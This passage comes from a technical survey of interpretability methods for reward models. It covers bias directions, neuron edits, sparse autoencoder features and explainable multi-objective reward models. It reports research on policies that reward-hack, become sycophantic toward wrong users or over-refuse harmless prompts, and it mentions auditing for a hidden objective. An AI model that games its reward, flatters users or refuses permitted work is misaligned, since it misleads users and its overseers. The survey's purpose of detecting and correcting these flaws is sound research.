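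Patching is slow because the network has to run again for every block. On one A100 graphics processor, Nadaf needed about 10 seconds per comparison for attribution and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 blocks. Patching all roughly 695 comparisons in the study would have taken about two weeks for each model. Nadaf patched only the first comparison in each category and computed the rank correlation between the size of each block's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods rank the blocks in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

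| Category (one comparison each) | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| **Mean** | **−0.26** | **−0.03** |

In Skywork's helpfulness comparison, the feed-forward blocks of layers 31, 30 and 29 had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The feed-forward blocks of layers 0 and 1 had the largest patching effects (30.31 and 11.53), followed by the attention block of layer 0 (6.09). The late blocks had almost no patching effect. In the correctness comparison, attention blocks from layers 9 to 14 had the largest effects.

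### Does redundancy explain the mismatch?

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that removing a late feed-forward block's output does little harm because parallel paths make up for it, while nothing later in the network can replace what the early blocks supply. Language models do behave like this to some extent. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how some attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) become more important when researchers switch off others, which weakens the correlation between a head's direct contribution and the effect of removing it.

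Redundancy can't account for the last feed-forward block, however. After it come only the rescaling and the reward head, and neither can make up for a missing output. If the block adds 5.60 points more to the better response than to the worse one, swapping its output at the last token must lower the total by 5.60 before rescaling. The reported effect was close to zero. (If 5.60 is instead the block's contribution to one response's score, and it adds about as much to the other, then a zero is what one would expect, but redundancy still isn't the reason.)

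A more likely cause is how the library handles length. Two responses rarely have the same number of tokens, and the patch copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. If the worse response is shorter, the last token of the better response keeps its own activations. The reward head uses only that token, so patching the last block has no effect. If the worse response is longer, the patch reaches the last token but replaces its activation with one from before the end of the worse response. Repeating the test on responses of equal token length would show how much of the mismatch comes from this.

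The very large effects of the early blocks are suspect too. Patching layer 0 lowered the score by 30.31, while the average gap between the better and worse responses in that category was 6.4. If this comparison was typical, the patched response scored far below the worse response, which should not happen if the patch carried over only the worse response's faults. It seems more likely that copying activations from different words at the same positions corrupted the input to every later layer. The library can flag patched activations that lie far from normal ones, but the paper reports no such check for these comparisons.

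How well attribution predicts patching in real reward models is therefore unclear. Nadaf acknowledges that the correlations are only point estimates. The significance tests don't help much because they treat the 64 blocks as the sample, so their results apply only to the single comparison tested.

### Bias probes on one to three pairs

The same study includes even smaller, quick tests for five biases. Each uses one to three pairs of responses and reports an effect size (the average change in score divided by its standard deviation). From two pairs, Nadaf got −2.08 for confident wording on Skywork and +2.40 on ArmoRM, which would mean that Skywork penalises confidence and ArmoRM rewards it. But an effect size from two pairs depends heavily on how close together the two changes are. Changes of −2 and −4 give −2.1, while changes of −2.9 and −3.1, which have the same average, give −21. The repetition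 test had one pair and produced an infinite effect size. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for a reliable result.

Another module looks for six concepts, including confidence, hedging and verbosity. For each, it averages the difference in activations between examples with and without the concept, adds multiples of the resulting direction $v$ to the activation, and records the score. On Skywork, the score rose in a straight line for all six. Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that the network represents the agreement concept as a direction, but it is much weaker evidence at the final layer, the library's default. There, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the score by $\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$ whatever $v$ stands for, apart from the rescaling, so almost any direction would give a straight line. The figures fit this explanation, since each concept's slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of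 the angle between its direction and $w$, as it would be for six random directions. Adding either confidence or hedging also raised the score, although the two are nearly opposites.

### Removing a direction

Directions like these are more useful when an auditor removes one and measures what changes on a large set of responses. Fein and colleagues did this for several biases. For each bias, they collected final activations at the last token for responses with the unwanted attribute and without it. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

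$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}\rVert}$$

To correct a score, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along $p$ before the reward head reads it:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, the usual setting, this removes the whole component. If there are several directions, they are first made perpendicular to one another so that any overlap between them is removed only once.

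Suppose again that each activation has two numbers, and let $w=(1,\,0.5)$. If the activations average $(5,5)$ for padded answers and $(2,1)$ for concise ones, the difference is $(3,4)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Removing this direction reverses the ranking of the two answers below.

| | Concise correct answer | Padded wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $h$ | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
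| Score before | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Component along $p$ | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Activation $h'$ | (1.44, −1.08) | (0, 0) |
| Score after | 0.9 | 0 |

Since the head is linear, changing the activation in this way is equivalent to changing the head:

$$w\cdot h' = \big(w-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

In the example, the new weights are $(0.4,\,-0.3)$. The correction changes only the weights used in the last step and leaves all 32 layers as they were. (Nadaf proposes the same operation, subtracting a concept's component from $w$, as a future experiment.) The correction can also shrink genuine differences in quality. Suppose a better-reasoned answer differs from a worse one by $(1,1)$. The original head gives it a lead of 1.5 points, but the edited head gives it a lead of only 0.1, because most of the genuine difference lay along $p$.

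### The biases of five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three models from Skywork's V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on the base model DeBERTa. The DeBERTa model gets 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely better than random scoring.

To measure length bias, they used school maths problems, whose answers anyone can check. Each problem had a wrong solution and a correct one, both averaging under 190 words, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scored higher than the wrong one, before and after they removed the length direction.

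| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa is biased towards long answers. The four newer models are biased against them, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model drops by 25 points when the correct solution is padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of the four, but did little for Skywork's Llama model. It also left DeBERTa slightly below chance on both kinds of solution, because its apparent accuracy had come entirely from length.

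The other measurements varied just as much between models. The hedging column shows, before and after removal, how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The agreement column shows how often a model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, counting only questions it ranked correctly when the user offered no opinion.

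| Reward model | Loss from hedging | Agreement with a wrong user | Average link to model style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63% | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43% | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 24% | 0.09 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58% | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 31% | 0.11 |

Every model penalised hedging, including all three from Skywork, although an older Skywork model had done the opposite on the two pairs in Nadaf's test. Removing the direction almost eliminated the penalty. The models then tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them wrongly, which is roughly what a designer would want.

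Position bias appeared when the prompt listed the possible answers. On multiple-choice maths questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied across the four answer positions with a standard deviation of 28 points. Removing the bias direction cut this to 4. The other four models had standard deviations of 8 to 17 points, and removing the direction lowered them by at most 3.

For model style, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that sounds like a particular language model. For each of 4,800 responses, they compared the probability that each of ten language models assigned to it with the probabilities from the other nine, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to score text higher when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned it a relatively high probability, with correlations from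 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues treat this as a bias, and it may partly be one, but the test doesn't control for quality. Responses to which a fairly capable model assigns high probability might also be better.

### What removal costs and how far it carries over

A correction has to leave the rest of the reward model intact. Removing the length or position directions lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues counted any loss under 5 points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but no model lost more than 2.3 points.

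Fein and colleagues derived the length direction only from maths problems, so they also tested its removal on RewardBench 2's broader mixture. For DeBERTa, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the newer models, it was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and removal raised it slightly. They regard this increase as the intended result, since the correction was meant to stop these models from penalising length. An auditor could also read it as a worse length bias. The correlation alone can't show which reading is right, because longer responses in the benchmark may simply be better.

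Best-of-64 selection is closer to real use, and the relevant correlation there is between length and score among responses to the same prompt. On maths problems, removal reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen responses rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose by 3.6 points, while no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2. On general prompts, where another language model judged the chosen responses with an adjustment for length, removal improved the choices for four models and made them worse for AllenAI's.

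The strength $\alpha$ also has to be chosen with care, because removing a direction completely can improve one model's calibration and worsen another's. Fein and colleagues tested calibration by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checking whether the level that scored highest matched the reward model's accuracy on the question. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. The Llama model's preferred level was already informative about whether the model was right, and complete removal lost most of that information. Removal at half strength kept the correlation at 0.35.

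At $\alpha=1.5$, the correlation was close to zero for all five models. A value above 1 subtracts more than the original component, which reverses the bias. In the two-number example, it would give the padded answer −2.5 and the concise one −0.4, so length would lower the score. The right strength differs between models, and finding it requires labelled data.

### Why agreement resisted correction

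Removing the direction for agreeing with the user worked much less well. For Skywork's 8B Qwen model on BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks, it cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57% to 17%. For AllenAI's model on maths questions, it raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

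The first result is unsurprising given the algebra, because the direction separates answers that agree with the user from answers that don't. Subtracting it lowers the reward for agreement whether the user is right or wrong. A better correction would need a direction for harmful agreement only. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the final activations to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five reward models. Classifiers for length and hedging scored from 0.81 to 1.00, and usually fell to near 0.5 once the researchers removed a single direction.

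They conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases and that agreement is a complex one. But the comparison is not quite even, because the classifier only had to tell long answers from short ones for length, while for agreement it had to tell bad agreement from good. An equivalent test for length would be to find a direction that separates padding from useful detail, which might be just as hard.

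### Editing neurons instead

Editing a direction in the final layer treats the bias after all the blocks have contributed to it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that intervenes earlier by editing individual neurons, the single numbers that the blocks compute along the way. CIRM covers five stylistic features that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with the count over 500 examples. When the model scores a new response, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, so that the model scores responses as though they all had the same style.

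The edits covered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and under 0.1% in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues compared them with two corrections that use only the length of the response. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character. The other, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates the usual effect of length by regression and subtracts it. On RewardBench, the regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs where the better response is shorter, but lowered it by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response is longer.

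CIRM avoided this trade-off, mainly because it changed very little. FsfairX's accuracy on the first group of pairs went from 77.9% to 78.0%. When FsfairX was used to choose responses for training data, it picked the longer one 63.2% of the time without CIRM and 63.4% with it. For GRM, which had many more edited neurons, that rate fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

CIRM looked better when policies were trained on these choices. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on GRM's choices, had a win rate of 47.5% against a reference model, or 37.5% after correcting for length. With CIRM, the rates were 50.1% and 41.9%. The per-character penalty gave a higher length-corrected rate, 44.5%, but lowered the uncorrected rate to 40.2%. With Gemma 2 as the policy, the gains from CIRM on GRM were smaller, and one measure fell. Shinoda and colleagues give no margins of error for these results.

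They also found that the style-related neurons lie mostly in the early layers, and suggest that the network picks up style through shallow processing. That is plausible, since bold type is visible in the tokens. But a neuron can track length without affecting the score, and CIRM edits thousands of neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them change the score.

### When one bias replaces another

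Removing a bias from the reward model may also lead the policy to exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) trained a policy with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The results of Shinoda and colleagues may be another example. A policy trained on GRM's choices with the per-character penalty wrote shorter answers than one trained without it, but used about a third more exclamation marks.

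Better benchmarks can't rule this out. Lamparth proves that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can look identical on every score computed from a fixed set of audit responses, even if the auditor knows the true reward of each one. The difference appears only in the new responses that a policy learns to write. The best-of-64 tests by Fein and colleagues are only a partial check, because they select from responses that a policy already produces, and no policy has learnt to exploit the corrected scores.

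### Circuits: proposals and experiments

Some researchers want to trace whole circuits, which are groups of neurons or attention heads that carry out one function together. For reward models, this is still mostly a proposal. Liu (2025) suggests in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward models have separate circuits for rare kinds of comparison, and that policies exploit these circuits because the circuits received little training. Liu proposes finding them by comparing activations on rare and common inputs, confirming them by patching, rating how vulnerable each one is, and giving the weak ones extra training.

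The paper is a self-described position paper with no experiments. Its evidence for specialised circuits comes from how language models process rare words, and it states a bound on the error for rare inputs without deriving it. Parts of the method would need fixing before anyone could test it. For example, the text treats consistent activations as a warning sign, but the vulnerability score goes up when they are inconsistent. The training loss also compares each score with a target value, but preference data only record which of two responses was preferred.

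*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) goes further with ordinary language models, studying how a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changes a model's choice. The researchers run the same question with and without the cue and patch single attention heads at the answer position, which avoids the mismatched lengths in Nadaf's comparison. They find a small set of heads in the middle and late layers, some of which attend to the suggested option while others affect the answer. In one test, patching three of the earlier heads reversed 17 of 76 changed answers. They also claim that the heads exist before alignment training, but the evidence for this is weaker because in base models they measured only where the heads attend and did not patch them one at a time.

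The design would suit reward models well. An auditor could score a wrong answer with and without the user's suggestion, then patch each attention head at the last token to see which ones add the extra points.

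## Sparse autoencoder features in reward models

Patching can show that an attention head adds points to a score, but not what the numbers in the head's output represent. Individual neurons can seldom be labeled by looking for what their most activating texts have in common, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one per neuron, and the network has to represent apologies, program code and insults. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. All three concepts change the first number, so that number has no single meaning. But if a text rarely contains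 more than one of the three, the two numbers together still show which one is present.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from a large collection of activations. It has a dictionary of vectors $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and it approximates each activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

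$$f=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-c)\big),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The encoder, a table of weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, computes a strength for every item in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its strength and adds the results to a fixed vector $c$. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$.

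Researchers call each dictionary item a feature. An SAE's features start without names, unlike the terms of a hand-written evaluation function, so a person or a language model labels each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active.

Other SAEs enforce sparsity by penalizing the sum of the strengths, which also shrinks the strengths that should stay. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this shrinkage in an artificial network small enough to check, by letting the active strengths readjust freely. They rose by 22.5% on average in an SAE with the penalty and barely moved in a TopK SAE.

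### From features to points

If the SAE reads the final activation, its sum carries over to the score. Write $\varepsilon$ for the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

$$r=w\cdot h+b=\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+(w\cdot c+b)+w\cdot\varepsilon$$

$w\cdot d_i$ is the number of points that feature $i$ adds per unit of strength, much like the weight on a pawn, and it is the same for every response. The second term is a constant, and the last is a remainder that no feature explains.

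For example, let $w=(2,1)$, let $b$ and $c$ be zero, and let a response have the activation $(0.5,\,2.3)$. Three features are active.

| Feature | Vector $d_i$ | Strength $f_i$ | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.2 | +4.4 |
| Apology | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Insult | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Unexplained | | | | +0.5 |
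| **Total** | | | | **+3.3** |

The features add up to $(0.2,\,2.4)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0.3,\,-0.1)$. This is an excellent reconstruction by the usual measure, because the remainder has less than 2% of the activation's squared length. But the remainder accounts for 15% of the score. If a rival response scored 3.0, the remainder's contribution would be larger than the gap between the two scores.

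The breakdown works only at the last layer. A feature in an earlier layer affects the score through the layers after it, so an auditor has to set its strength to zero, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes. Researchers call this ablating the feature.

### Ablating features in a preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) posted an early study of this kind, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, on an AI safety research forum. They examined a preference model (an older name for a reward model) built on the 6.9-billion-parameter GPT-J. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers, ranging from layer 2 to layer 20. They then selected the 2,000 human comparisons, out of about 155,000, in which the model's scores for the two responses differed most.

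Ablating every feature would have taken too long, so the researchers used a fast linear approximation to pick the 300 features per layer that seemed to matter most. They then ablated those features and measured the actual change in score. Measuring the change directly was sensible, because attribution and patching disagreed badly in Nadaf's tests of reward models.

The features pointed to some crude patterns in the model's scoring. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others were active on pieces of web addresses, which the model penalised so heavily that an answer with a made-up link scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. The model also gave higher scores to answers that said "Thank you. No problem!" or told users they were right. Riggs and Brinkmann confirmed these patterns by writing new answers with and without the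 phrases, so the findings don't depend on the SAE alone.

The ablations explained only part of each effect. Removing the five most important features for web addresses left a reward gap between answers with and without links, and removing three features for admitting a mistake eliminated only part of the bonus. Examining features for names of films and famous people produced no useful findings.

A reader of the post asked whether an SAE was necessary, since developers already read high-scoring answers, guess what the model rewards and test the guess with an edit. Riggs and Brinkmann had not compared the two methods. The reply was that features also show what else an edit has changed. For instance, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also delete its final full stop, which a punctuation feature would show. Checking edits this way may be one of the better uses for an SAE.

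### Choosing training data by feature

Features can also help find bad examples in a reward model's training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They fitted an SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, three-quarters of the way through each network.

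To find the features related to safety, they added up each feature's strength over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$, the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4 when $C=100$. GPT-4o then rated the features with the most extreme scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety, and 32 got the top mark.

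Each comparison in the training data then gets a score, which is high if the chosen response has much more of the "safe" features, and less of the "unsafe" ones, than the rejected response. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring comparisons, which might be mislabelled, and trained a new reward model on the rest. In a separate test, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons to see how much this harmed the model. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of the original RewardBench.

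| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Remove 4% by the model's own score gap | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| Remove 4% by features | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reverse 5% by the model's own score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Reverse 5% by features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the labels of comparisons chosen by their features cut safety accuracy by about 20 points and left chat accuracy intact, so the features identify the comparisons that teach safety. The result from cleaning the data is less clear because the gain was small. The larger model rose from 94.9 to 96.5 at the 4% setting, which was the best of five for both models, and the tables give no margins of error.

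In these experiments, Shi and colleagues changed the data but did not change any features inside the reward model. The results show that the features are a good guide to which comparisons concern safety, but not that the reward model uses those features to compute its scores. A linear probe, or GPT-4o reading the comparisons directly, might have sorted the comparisons just as well.

The top-ranked feature, 1472, also shows how a label can mislead. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score is +0.59, which by the formula means that it was more active in the chosen responses, which should be the safer ones. Perhaps the feature is active on refusals that name the harm in question, in which case the label would be wrong to describe the content as engaging in or promoting that harm.

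### Building the dictionary into the score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the unexplained remainder by putting the SAE in the path of the score. Their model is called SARM. They first train an SAE on the middle layer of Llama 3, using the activations at the ends of 50 million stretches of web text. Then they throw away the decoder and all the later layers, freeze the encoder, and attach a reward head to the feature strengths:

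$$r=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Finally, they train the head and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference comparisons published by Skywork, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features. At most 192 of them are active for any response, and the score is exactly the sum of their contributions.

The resulting model, SARM, has 4.3 billion parameters and scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters. Two smaller versions of SARM score only 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the SAE encoder with a random one of the same size lowers SARM's score to 68.4, so the learned dictionary helps. These results suggest that a reward model can score responses through a sparse dictionary without a large loss of accuracy. They do not establish that a readable reward model can match the best unreadable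 ones, because the comparison with Skywork leaves out its V2 series, which includes a model that has topped the benchmark.

An exact sum is useful only if its terms can be interpreted. GPT-4o labelled the features by reading texts that activate them, and some labels fit loosely. One positively weighted feature is labelled "ethical considerations", but its examples include a stock closing line inviting further questions. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include a joke set in a bar and advice on living under an alias. Training may add to the problem. The encoder is frozen, but the layers below it keep changing to fit the comparisons, and no reconstruction loss keeps the features' meanings from shifting. The labels describe the features after this training, but nothing in the training favours features with a single meaning.

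Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most closely linked to safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and examined the scores on RewardBench 2. Scores for correct responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

Part of that result follows from the algebra, since doubling $w_i$ must add $w_i f_i$ to the score of every response in which the feature is active. The experiment therefore tests where the feature is active, and it seems to be active mainly where it should be. But "everything else" combines the bad responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts. If the change had also raised the scores of the bad responses, the increase could be hard to see in such a large group. A designer would want to know whether the model ranked safe answers above unsafe ones more often after the change.

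### Rebuilding a reward from a policy

An auditor may have a policy but no access to the reward model that trained it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to recover the reward from the policy's behaviour. For each prompt, they take one response from the policy after RLHF and four from the same model before it. They then train a new network $R$, with 98 million parameters, to pick out the response that came from the trained policy:

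$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula if there is one alternative instead of four. The trained policy's response replaces the one an annotator preferred. As with ordinary comparisons, the data fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. The method also treats any difference between the two sets of responses as something the reward favoured, including side effects of training.

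Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on policies trained on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but their table shows lower values. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original policies, so the two sets of policies behaved similarly.

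They then fitted an SAE to the rebuilt network's final activations, where the score splits into features as in the example above. The SAE's training loss has an extra term, $\lambda\,(w\cdot h-w\cdot\hat h)^2$, which penalises exactly the errors that would change the score. Their published settings omit the dictionary size.

The next step compares each feature's average contribution on a few hundred examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. If a feature normally adds 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 points on the hacked examples, it is 3 standard deviations above normal. This step flags any feature that adds points and is more than 2 standard deviations above normal. It flagged 22 features for a policy that had learnt to write long answers, with labels such as verbosity, restatement and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for a policy that refused too often.

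Finally, they retrained the policies on the rebuilt reward, either leaving out the flagged features or subtracting points for them. The excess reward in the table is the gap between the flawed reward and the true reward in a test where both were known. The table's refusal rates come from a separate test.

| Training | Excess reward | Refusals, harmless prompts | Refusals, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
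| Original flawed reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, the best rival method | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features left out | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

This is the only one of the four studies that changed features in a reward and then trained a policy on the result. The size of the improvement from removing the flagged features suggests that they were relevant, but the labelled examples of hacking may explain much of it. Beigi and colleagues did not compare their method with fitting a linear probe to the same examples and subtracting its output from the reward, so it is unclear what the dictionary adds. They acknowledge that needing examples also limits the method to kinds of hacking that somebody has already noticed.

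### Missing, split and absorbed features

An SAE's features don't capture whatever it fails to reconstruct, and this may be a particular problem for reward models. In the GPT-J preference model, the SAE on layer 20, the deepest of the six, reconstructed the activations poorly. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that activations in the later layers of a reward model may not be sums of a few features. SARM avoids this reconstruction error by design, and the extra loss term in *IR3* should reduce it, although Beigi and colleagues don't report how much of the score is left unexplained.

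A second problem is that a dictionary may split one concept across several features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one. The penalty on web addresses was spread in this way over features for "https", slashes and ".com". An auditor who ranks individual features by their contribution can therefore miss a large bias made up of many small contributions.

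They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Their example is a feature for words that start with S, which stays inactive on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. In a reward model, a feature for flattery might stay inactive on "Great question!" because that phrase has its own feature. An auditor would then see the flattery feature contribute little to the scores of responses that contain the most common kind of flattery.

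The dictionary also depends on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, though common and clear features are more stable than rare ones. The list of 22 features for long answers might look quite different in a second run. An auditor can train several SAEs and trust only the features that recur, but this takes several times the compute.

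### Features that stay inactive

Bal tested a more basic assumption, that a feature whose vector points in the right direction also responds to the right inputs. The audit used an artificial network, so the correct directions are known. The network compresses 32 concepts into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. A well-trained SAE had a closely matching dictionary vector for each of the 22. But for two of these concepts, the matching feature was never active when the concept was present, even though the vectors matched almost perfectly.

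The cause was superposition. The network had stored these two concepts as the exact opposites of two others, and the SAE had learnt one vector for each opposed pair. The encoder lets through only positive strengths, so each feature responded to one concept in its pair and not the other. Ablating the feature had no effect on the other concept, but adding the reversed vector produced it. If a reward model stored praise and insults as opposites, a monitor that tracked only one feature could miss every insult.

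According to the audit's abstract, up to 77% of the recovered features in a badly trained SAE were inactive in this way. That figure counts 17 of 22 matches, and most of the 17 apparently failed the study's own standard for a recovered feature. In a more careful rerun, the share was 3 of 18. Bal also tried a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small and found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, with one match inactive. These numbers are tiny, come from a single independent researcher, and don't involve a reward model, but they are a good reason to check any feature by intervention before relying on it. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks: whether ablating the feature removes the effect, whether activating it alone produces the effect, and whether it changes anything else.

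### Do simpler methods work better?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, reported that classifiers built from SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the model's activations at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team tested both on kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Training the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

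The result matters for reward models because many of the biases that auditors worry about are already known. An auditor who suspects a length bias can compute a direction for it, as Fein and colleagues did, without training a dictionary of thousands of features. Improving SAEs on the standard quality measures may not help either, since Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

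Defenders of SAEs reply that this was the wrong task for them, since a linear probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones, and the survey by Barez and colleagues gives similar advice. On this view, SAEs are suited to finding that a preference model penalizes web addresses, but less suited to sorting comparisons by safety. Auditors have also used SAEs to look for an objective that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, which a later section covers.

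The best recent evidence for this reply comes from preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to describe what a set of comparisons contains, without a predefined list of attributes. It separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators actually express. If the responses within each comparison never differ in humour, for example, the data can't be used to tell whether annotators like jokes. Across the paper's seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict about the annotators' choices. An auditor can use a list of these features to decide which biases to test for in a reward model trained on the same data.

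## Reward models built to explain their scores

People name an SAE's features only after training, and some of the names turn out to be wrong. A designer can instead choose the names first, as a chess programmer does, and train a network to produce a number for each. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM this way in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a score that a person could break down into its parts, so that someone who found, for example, that 60% of it came from length could change that.

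### How ArmoRM computes a score

They started from FsfairX, the 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3, froze all its layers and replaced its reward head with 19 new ones. Each computes a labelled score from the final activation:

$$r_i = w_i\cdot h$$

The weights come from linear regression on ratings, not from comparisons. The ratings come from eight datasets in which people or language models scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and the readability of code. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores because human annotators rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another under different instructions. The meaning of each label therefore depends on how a particular group of raters used the word.

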